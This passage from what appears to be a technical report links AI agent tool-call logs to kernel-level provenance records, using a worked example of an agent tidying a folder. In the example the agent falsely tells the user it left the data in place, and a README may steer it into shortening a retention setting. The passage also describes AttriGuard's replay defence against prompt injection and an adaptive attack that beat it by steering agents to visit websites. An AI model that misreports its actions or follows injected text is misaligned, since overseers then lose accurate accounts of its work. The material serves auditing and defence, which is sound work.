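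The language runtime can track these switches within the process. Node.js' *Asynchronous context tracking* describes classes that attach a value to a piece of asynchronous work and carry it through all the callbacks that follow. A framework could use these classes to keep the current tool call's identifier available, but the kernel has no access to that value.

Under an OpenTelemetry proposal, scottgerring's *OTEP* (2026), a tracing library writes the current trace and span identifiers to a variable belonging to the thread whenever that thread switches to different work, in a format that outside programs can find and read. Support is optional for tracing libraries because some language runtimes may have no efficient way to detect each switch. OpenTelemetry's maintainers had merged the proposal into the specification's repository by July, according to Datadog (2026). Datadog's own Python tracing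 library can now publish these identifiers on Linux.

The proposal was written for performance profilers, but a security monitor can use the same variable. Gui774ume's *Implementation of Otel 4947 thread context* is a change to Datadog's monitor that does this. When a thread opens a file, an eBPF program finds the thread's variable, checks that its contents are valid and copies the two identifiers into the event's record. The copied identifiers are the cross-layer link that T1 needs. In the accompanying test, a program publishes known identifiers and opens a file, and the captured event must contain the same identifiers. In April 2026 the change was still unfinished, worked only on x86-64 processors and didn't yet support Node.js or Go.

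Even with that support, Node.js would be awkward because it passes many file operations to a pool of worker threads. The thread that writes `config.yaml` may not be the one that published T1's identifier.

Linking is simpler for an editing tool that belongs to the framework, because the framework has the file open and can get its disk and inode number from the kernel. It can also compute a checksum of the contents before and after the edit. T1's event would then identify the file that changed and its exact resulting contents. The kernel monitor recorded a write by process 4100 to the same inode between T1's start and end, so that record matches T1's event. The write to `session.log` doesn't match, because it went to a different inode.

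Two calls editing the same file at once would still be ambiguous, so the framework should allow only one edit to a file at a time. If the framework saves by replacing the old file with a new one, it has to record both inode numbers.

### Shells and servers that stay open

Some frameworks start one shell and send it a series of commands, so that a change of folder in one command still applies to the next. The environment that Tetragon recorded when the shell started then belongs to the first call, or to none. The framework would have to set the variable again before every command:

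```
export TRACEPARENT=00-5f2d8c1ab3e94760a1c2d3e4f5061728-9a41c07be25d3f68-01
python3 tidy.py
```

Programs that the shell starts from then on inherit the new value. But the shell handles some commands itself, such as `echo done > status.txt`, where it writes the file without starting a program, so Tetragon has no new environment to record. Start and end marks are enough here, because the shell normally runs one foreground command at a time. Alternatively, the framework could start a new shell for every command and restore the working folder itself.

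A tool server handles requests from several calls, possibly at once, so each request has to carry its own context. In MCP, the context can travel in the message's `_meta` field. Like the framework, the server must then put the context in the environment of any command it starts, publish it on the thread that does the work, or report the identity of each file it changes. If the server doesn't use the context, its file activity can be traced only to the server process.

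A server may also combine changes from several tool calls into one write. The graph then has to allow edges from the resulting file version to each of those calls.

### Work that outlasts the call

A command can return while a process it started keeps running. If T2 had started `tidy.py` in the background, T2's result might have arrived before the script deleted anything. The script's process would still have T2's identifier in its environment, so the link to T2 would hold, but the script could keep making changes after the recorded end of the call. The kernel monitor should record when each process exits, and an investigator should treat the list of T2's changes as provisional until all of T2's processes have ended.

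A framework's own trace can be incomplete for background work. According to Anthropic's monitoring page, when Claude Code moves a web search or page request to the background, its trace omits the output that arrives later.

A scheduled job is harder, because cron starts it with a fresh environment. Claude Code has a mechanism that points to a solution. If a hook postpones a tool call, Claude Code saves the trace context of the turn the call came from, and the call's spans join that turn's trace when it finally runs. A framework could save the context with a scheduled job in the same way, by writing it into the crontab entry:

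```
0 * * * * TRACEPARENT=00-5f2d8c1ab3e94760a1c2d3e4f5061728-c07e19a4d2b86f35-01 python3 tidy.py
```

Every hourly run would have the same span identifier, that of the call that scheduled the job, and process identity would distinguish one run from another. For this to work, the framework has to recognise that the model is scheduling something, which is easiest if it offers a separate scheduling tool so that the model doesn't have to edit the crontab through a shell.

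### Choosing a channel

A second way to get an identifier into the kernel's record, besides the environment variable, is to give each call its own control group, or cgroup, as the latest version of ExecWeave can. *AgentCgroup* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, built to limit how much memory and processor time each tool call uses. A wrapper intercepts every command the framework runs through `bash -c`, creates a group for it, moves the process into the group and removes the group when the command exits. The wrapper requires no change to the framework.

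The wrapper names each group after a process number and a time, which doesn't identify the tool call. It could link the group to the call by reading `TRACEPARENT` from its own environment and saving it with the group's number. The kernel monitor would then only have to record group numbers, and a program that cleared its environment would stay in the group. The wrapper would have to keep the group until every process in it had ended, including background processes.

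The next option is eBPF task storage, the in-kernel storage that Agent-Warden can use for its process marks. An eBPF program could read `TRACEPARENT` when a process starts, store it there and copy it to each child. But Cui and colleagues keep a single mark on the main thread that all of a process's threads share. Telling apart calls inside process 4100 would require a separate value for each thread and an update at every switch. A related OpenTelemetry proposal would need the same updates. It uses a shared eBPF map, with room for 16,384 entries, to store the current trace and span identifiers under each process and thread number.

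Linux's audit log also accepts messages from programs with the `CAP_AUDIT_WRITE` privilege. A framework could write "T2 started process 4210" into the same log as the system calls. The message has to name the new process, because the log would otherwise connect it only to the framework's own process, 4100. A small helper program could hold the privilege so that the framework doesn't need it.

In a system like PASSv2, the framework would create an object for T2 and attach records to it. This approach suits T1 best because the framework would submit the edit and its provenance in one operation.

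| Channel | Separates T2 from T3? | Covers T1? | Follows background processes? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Yes | No | Yes, if they inherit it | A monitor that captures variables |
| Control group per call | Yes | No | Yes, unless something moves them out | Permission to create groups |
| eBPF task storage | Yes | Only with an update at every switch | Yes, if an eBPF program copies the value to children | A privileged eBPF program |
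| Audit message | Yes, if it names the process | Yes, if no other call overlaps | Through process lineage | `CAP_AUDIT_WRITE` |
| PASSv2-style object | Yes | Yes, with the exact version | Through observed records | A modified kernel |

On ordinary Linux, the most practical approach is probably for the framework to set an environment variable for commands, add a control group where the user's permissions allow one, and use its own file records for its editing tools. None of these methods covers an unrelated program that later reads one of the files, so the graph has to connect that program to the tool call through file versions.

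### Agent libOS: recording each operation in the runtime

Another approach is to have agents act only through software that records everything they do. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that sits between the model and the machine. The runtime defines operations for reading a file, running a command, using Git and calling an outside server. It checks each operation against the agent's permissions and then carries it out itself.

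For an operation with outside effects, the runtime works through five steps:

1. It works out exactly which resource the request concerns and who is asking.
2. It saves a record of what it is about to do, linked to the tool call, before any outside code runs.
3. It checks the permissions again and carries out the operation.
4. It records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown.
5. It settles the account of resources used.

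The "unknown" outcome is for crashes. If the runtime stops after sending an instruction but before receiving the reply, the effect may or may not have happened. The runtime doesn't treat a timeout or a dead process as evidence that the effect didn't happen, so it won't repeat the operation automatically.

These records form a tree that leads from the model request through the tool call to the effect, so nobody has to match two logs afterwards. For each model request, the runtime also lists which stored items it included or left out and why, information that no kernel record could supply.

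Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks. It performed 119 effects, all authorised and each with a matching audit record. When a simple wrapper around the tools ran the same tasks, only 13 passed the safety checks and no effect had an audit record. Because scripts took the place of a model, these results show that the recording works on the chosen operations but give little evidence of what a model might attempt. Twelve further runs with a real model also passed their safety checks. Zhang didn't measure how much the runtime slows an agent down.

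In the tidied-folder example, Agent libOS would record T1 fully, because the edit would be one of its own file operations. It would record T2 as a single shell operation. `tidy.py` would run as an ordinary program with the user's access to the disk, and the record would not show that it deleted `old.csv`. Zhang states that the system doesn't try to record provenance for the whole machine.

If the agent had written the clean-up script itself as one of Agent libOS's TypeScript tools, the deletion would have its own record, because these tools are meant to affect the machine through the runtime. A runtime like this therefore suits agents that mostly use its own operations better than it suits coding agents, which spend much of their time running other people's programs. The runtime could also set `TRACEPARENT` whenever it ran a shell command, which would combine the two approaches.

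### The joined graph

With these links in place, the records of the tidied folder form one graph. As in PROV, the arrows point back in time.

```
Framework's records
  T1 → M1 → P1  "Shorten the retention period"
  T2 → M2 → P2  "Tidy the folder"
  T3 → M3 → P3  "Check the labels" (sub-agent)

Cross-layer links
  config.yaml v2 → T1      matched by file identity
  process 4210   → T2      matched by trace context
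  process 4220   → T3      matched by trace context

Kernel monitor's records
  config.yaml v2 → 4100             written by
  4210           → 4100             started by
  4220           → 4100             started by
  4211           → 4210             started by
  4211           → config.yaml v2   read
  old.csv v1     → 4211             deleted by
  folder v2      → 4211             changed by (5.20 s)
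  4220           → folder v2        listed (5.21 s)
  labels.csv v2  → 4220             written by
  summary.csv v1 → 4211             written by
  folder v3      → 4211             changed by (5.25 s)
  4300           → summary.csv v1   read (60.00 s)
  report.html v1 → 4300             written by
```

The graph includes two reads that the original table left out. At 5.21 seconds, `check.py` lists the files in the folder. A minute into the session, the user runs a separate program, process 4300, which turns the summary into a web page.

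The folder also has versions, because creating or deleting a file changes the folder's list of names. PROV has a "was invalidated by" edge for events like the deletion of `old.csv`, so the graph can keep the file's history after the file is gone.

### Three queries

To find which call deleted `old.csv`, the query starts at the file and follows "deleted by" to process 4211, then "started by" to process 4210, which is linked to call T2. From T2 it can continue to the model request and the plan step, "Tidy the folder".

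The query has to stop at the first tool call it reaches. Process 4210's parent is the framework, process 4100, which also started T3's process and carried out T1's edit, so a query that continued to the parent would return all three calls.

Another path runs from process 4211 through `config.yaml` v2 to T1, which shows that the process read the setting T1 had changed. The answer should list T1 separately, as a possible influence on the deletion rather than the call that performed it.

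**What did T2 change?** This query runs the other way, from T2 to process 4210 and its descendants, then collects everything they wrote, changed or deleted. It returns the deletion of `old.csv`, the new file `summary.csv`, and the two new versions of the folder that resulted. `labels.csv` isn't on the list because it leads to T3.

The query must not follow reads, or it would also return `report.html`, which depends on T2's output but which T2 didn't change. The list covers only what the monitor recorded, so detecting whether a script had sent data over the network would also require a record of its connections.

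**Which later reads complicate reversing T2?** The third query takes each version on that list and finds the processes outside T2 that read it.

| Reader | What it read | What it then wrote | Question for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4220, `check.py` (T3) | The folder's list of files, without `old.csv` | `labels.csv` v2 | Would the labels differ if `old.csv` had been there? |
| 4300, run by the user | `summary.csv` v1 | `report.html` v1 | Should the page be rebuilt or deleted? |

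In the first row, `check.py` never opened a file that T2 had written, but it may have skipped `old.csv` because the file was no longer there. A monitor that records only reads of file contents would miss this possible link. It should also record folder listings and failed attempts to open a file, since a program can act on either.

T2's result, "summary written", also creates a dependency inside the agent, because it goes into the conversation and every later model request may include it. If the query followed that edge, it would return everything the agent did for the rest of the session. The query would be more useful if it showed these requests separately from programs that read the files. Records of what went into each request, like Agent libOS's lists, could then rule out requests that no longer included T2's result.

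The user can now decide what to reverse. Before deleting `summary.csv`, they should check that it is still the version T2 wrote, since someone may have added to it. Agent libOS makes a similar check for Git, allowing a change only if the repository still matches an earlier reading. The user can then restore `old.csv` from a backup and run `check.py` again. They also need to change `keep_days` back to 365, or the next run of `tidy.py` would delete the restored file.

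## How much does a linked record prove?

In the joined graph, a path leads from the deleted `old.csv` to process 4211, then to T2, and then to the user's prompt, U1. To conclude from this path that the prompt made the agent delete the file, a reader must accept four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The framework reported a call | The log has an entry for T2 | The entry, and a reason to trust both the program that wrote it and whoever has kept it since |
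| The kernel recorded an effect | Process 4211 deleted `old.csv` | A kernel-level record, from a monitor that covers deletions |
| The two belong together | Process 4211 ran as part of T2 | An identifier in both records, or a match that rules out the alternatives |
| An instruction caused the call | The agent requested T2 because of U1 | A comparison with what the agent would have done without U1 |

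Accepting that the deletion happened takes the fewest assumptions, because the kernel carried it out and the monitor recorded it without the framework's help. The link between T2 and the process is partly observed and partly disclosed. Tetragon can observe that process 4210 started with a certain value in `TRACEPARENT`, but the framework chose that value. If a bug gave T2's shell the value meant for T3, the link would be wrong even though the identifiers in the two records matched.

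An inferred link also needs a record complete enough to rule out other candidates. As with ExecWeave's grades, a conclusion that relies on several of these claims is only as strong as the weakest one.

### Checking the program that sends the record

A disclosed record is a program's report about itself, so it is only as reliable as that program. A buggy framework may report the wrong call, and one that someone has tampered with may report anything. A kernel monitor can check some of what the framework discloses, such as whether a command started or a file changed, but not which sub-agent requested the command or which plan step it belonged to, because those things exist only inside the framework.

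In 2015, Bates, Tian and colleagues, in *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, proposed a partial remedy. Their recorder, Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), treats applications as untrusted and accepts their records only after checking which program sent them. They call this attested disclosure, and it works as follows:

1. Before Linux runs a program, a kernel feature called the Integrity Measurement Architecture computes a hash of the program file, a short value that changes if the file does. The kernel keeps a list of these hashes and uses a security chip to protect it.
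2. The running program opens a local connection to LPM's recorder and sends its provenance.
3. The recorder gets the sender's process number from the connection and uses it to find the path of the program file.
4. It looks up that file's hash in the kernel's list.
5. It accepts the provenance only if the hash matches a version known to be good.

Bates and colleagues tried this with ImageMagick, a set of image-processing tools. One of its commands can convert `a.png` and `b.png` to JPEG in a single run, and an observer of system calls must link both new files to both old ones. Their modified version discloses which input produced which output. The recorder checks the program before adding these more precise edges to the graph. An agent framework could disclose in the same way that T1 caused the edit to `config.yaml` but not the routine write to `session.log`.

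The check shows that the program file was unaltered when Linux loaded it. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't protect against false records if an attacker takes over the program afterwards. They add that the check would be enough for a program already known to be correct, for instance through formal verification. That condition is hard to meet for a large agent framework with frequent releases.

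For a framework written in Python, the path in step 3 would lead to the Python interpreter, whose hash is the same whatever script it runs. The recorder would therefore also need hashes of the framework's scripts and libraries. Settings matter too, because an unmodified copy of Claude Code may export full commands or omit them, depending on its configuration.

Even a complete check of the framework would not establish that what the model writes is true. In the example, the agent tells the user that it left the original data in place. A framework that works correctly would record that sentence exactly, but the sentence would still be false. Similarly, if the model says that it ran `tidy.py` to remove temporary files, the check supports the claim that the model gave this reason, but not that it was the real one. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or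 act on a stored memory that it never mentions.

Someone could also alter an accurate record later. In a 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish traces that a system only logs from tamper-evident traces, in which later changes are detectable, and attested traces, which a trusted component certifies. None of the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared mentioned signing, tamper evidence or attestation. A reader therefore has to trust whoever holds the trace, which is a problem if that is the company being investigated.

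ExecWeave, which appeared after the survey, signs the log that links process groups to tool calls. By contrast, Zhang states that an administrator with direct access to Agent libOS's database can alter its records. Signing helps only against changes made after an entry is signed, because a system can also sign a false entry.

### When the two records disagree

If the framework's log and the kernel-level record conflict, at least one of them is incomplete or wrong, or the rule for matching them has failed. An investigator can start by examining the conflict.

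Suppose that, eight seconds into the session, the kernel monitor records process 4100 starting a program that connects to an outside server, but the framework's log has no tool call after T3. This is an effect without a declared call. The framework may have been checking for updates or running a hook that the user installed, or it may have lost the log entry before exporting it. Unauthorized code may also have been running inside the framework. Running the same version of the framework with no tool calls would show which connections are routine. A connection that this run doesn't explain deserves a closer look, even though neither record is alarming on its own.

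The deletion of `old.csv` is more ordinary, because the log does contain T2 and omits only what T2 did. Wong and Chen note that a tool may start other programs, access undeclared files or contact a server through a library, and that the framework's log may not record these actions separately. An investigator who treated every such omission as suspicious would soon have too many to investigate.

A declared call can also have no recorded effect. Suppose the framework reports that the sub-agent read `labels.csv` and received its contents, but the monitor has no record of process 4100 opening the file. Wong and Chen warn that file contents in a framework's report do not prove that the operating system read the file. The framework may have supplied a copy kept in memory, in which case the sub-agent would have worked from an old version if the file had since changed. Alternatively, the read may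 have happened on another computer, the monitor may have missed it, or the report may be false.

The meaning of a missing record therefore depends on how the recorder works. LPM refuses any operation it fails to record, so if its record shows no deletion, that is good evidence that no deletion took place on that machine. However, the computer stops working if someone overloads the recorder. Claude Code keeps running when it can't export its telemetry, so a missing tool call is much weaker evidence that no call took place.

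LPM, however, records events only after the kernel's permission checks have passed, so an attempt the kernel refused leaves nothing in the graph. If the framework had requested a deletion that the user's account wasn't allowed to make, the result would look like a declared call without an effect. The investigator would need the access-control log to see the refusal.

Agreement between the records is most convincing when they come from independent sources. When AgentSight works from an agent's own session files, for example, a match with the framework's log adds little evidence, because the same program may have produced both.

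### Why a prompt that comes first may not be the cause

The user's prompt came before T1 and T2, but so did the rest of the conversation, including the framework's standing instructions and any file the agent had read. The user asked only for a tidy folder. Suppose the agent read a README in the data folder that advises deleting data after a month, and then changed `keep_days` from 365 to 30. The path from T1 back to U1 would be the same whether the agent chose 30 itself or took it from the README.

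*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* makes a similar point about file deletions. The same deletion may carry out a legitimate request or result from malicious text that the agent retrieved, and tracing low-level events can't distinguish the two. A record that the agent read the README would identify a possible influence, but it would not show that the README changed what the agent did.

Zhang claims only that the links in Agent libOS are "explicit structural relations" among records. They don't establish why the model requested a particular call, and even a complete set of links doesn't show that the action was safe or that the model reasoned correctly.

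Wang and colleagues do not count time order as a provenance relation. In their scheme, one step depends on another if removing the second would have changed the first. Ordinary logs can't establish this, however detailed they are, because they record only what happened. An auditor can reconstruct a run from them, but needs replay to find out what would have happened otherwise. Wang and colleagues advise anyone building an auditable agent to log each step and spend the remaining budget on the ability to replay runs and on people to judge whether evidence supports the agent's claims.

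*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to defend agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. When the model proposes a tool call, AttriGuard holds it back and queries the same model again with the same user task and past actions. It changes only the text that earlier tools returned, which a second model rewrites to keep the facts but weaken anything that reads like an order. For example, an instruction to send a report becomes a neutral remark that the text calls for sending one. If the model proposes an equivalent call in the replay, AttriGuard lets the original call run. If not, it attributes the call to the outside text and blocks it. The past actions stay fixed because two free runs could diverge for unrelated reasons.

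The replay stands in for a comparison that nobody can usually make directly. He and colleagues define the influence of outside text on a call as a difference between two logarithms:

```
control effect = log p(call) − log p₀(call)
```

Here *p* is the probability that the model makes the call after reading the original text, and *p₀* is the probability after reading the same text with its power to steer the model removed. If *p* is 0.8 and *p₀* is 0.1, the control effect is log 8, or about 2.1. If both are 0.8, it is zero. Hosted models don't expose these probabilities, so as a rough substitute AttriGuard replays the step once and checks whether the call reappears.

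On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, none of four standard kinds of attack succeeded against AttriGuard. In a further test by He and colleagues, an automated attacker had full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and six with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a particular website, which could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task. AttriGuard also roughly tripled the time per task, from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 with Llama.

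This weakness could affect the README case. Deleting old data is a plausible part of tidying a folder, so T1 might well survive the replay even if the number 30 came from the README. Its survival also wouldn't show that U1 caused the call, because AttriGuard never removes the user's instruction. To test that, an investigator would have to replay the request with U1 changed or left out. They would need the same model version, the full text of the conversation, and several runs, since a model's replies vary. They would also have to intercept the tool calls so that the replays didn't delete the files again.

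### Who may read the joined record?

Keeping the full conversation makes such a test possible, but it also creates a record that many people should not see. In *Securing Provenance*, Braun and colleagues argue that data and its provenance may need different access rules. In one of their examples, an employee may read her own performance review but not learn which colleagues contributed to it. In another, a university applicant may know who wrote her letters of recommendation and when they were sent, but may not read them. The provenance is more sensitive than the data in the first case and less sensitive in the second, so neither set of permissions can be derived from the other.

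Both situations can arise with an agent. A manager might share `summary.csv` with a whole department, although the prompt that led to it reveals that the figures are for a round of redundancies. An outside auditor might need to confirm that T2 deleted `old.csv` without reading the prompt or the file.

Traces can also contain secrets that don't appear in any of the final files. A command may include a password, and a tool's output may quote a customer's details. Joining the records increases the risk, because anyone who can search the graph can go from a harmless file to the prompt and commands behind it.

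The edges of a graph can reveal information even when the text is hidden. Braun and colleagues note that if an employee has only four co-workers, the number of people who contributed to her review, or the date of the review, may reveal who they were. In an agent's graph, an edge might show that the agent read `salaries.csv` shortly before it wrote a letter to one employee. A reader could guess a good deal from that without opening either file. Ordinary permissions protect individual items such as files, and Braun and colleagues leave open how to control access to the relationships between them.

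A framework can still reduce the exposure by keeping prompts, commands and outputs in a separate store with stricter permissions, and putting only identifiers in the graph. Agent libOS also has an option, off by default, to reduce old records of model calls and outside effects to summaries and then to hashes, while keeping their identifiers, outcomes and links. If someone later produces a copy of a prompt, its hash will show whether it matches the one the system recorded. But hashes poorly protect short or predictable text, because anyone who has the hash can test guesses against it.

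An organisation also cannot replay a conversation if it stores only hashes of the text. To investigate causes, it has to keep the sensitive text itself for as long as it might need to run the replay test.

### How well do benchmarks test the whole chain?

None of the 25 entries in Wang and colleagues' catalogue of benchmarks evaluates the complete chain they describe, which covers evidence, tools, memory, traces, safety and recovery. One of the closest is TaintBench, which tests whether a tool can follow the influence of untrusted text through an agent's run. It fully labels traces, tool calls, memory and attacks, but only partly covers supporting evidence and work by several agents. Wang and colleagues also grouped the benchmarks into six families, none of which had strong coverage of provenance relations or recovery from mistakes.

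Wang and colleagues built their catalogue of 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, and no independent reviewer checked their ratings, so they may have missed a suitable benchmark. The catalogue also has no category for operating-system records, so a benchmark could satisfy every category and still not test whether a system had linked T2 to the right process.

Yu and colleagues' test with ten websites could be adapted to replayed tool calls to measure how often a system gets that link right. Completeness is harder to test because a trace contains no record of what is missing from it. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring other systems against a reference framework that records everything.

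Causes would take the most work, since every possible dependency needs at least one replay. People may also disagree about the correct answer, for example over whether a passage that the agent read but didn't need counts as a dependency. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend against a single accuracy score that mixes edges someone can check against a log with edges that rest on judgment. A benchmark for joined graphs could score links between tool calls and processes separately from links between instructions and tool calls.
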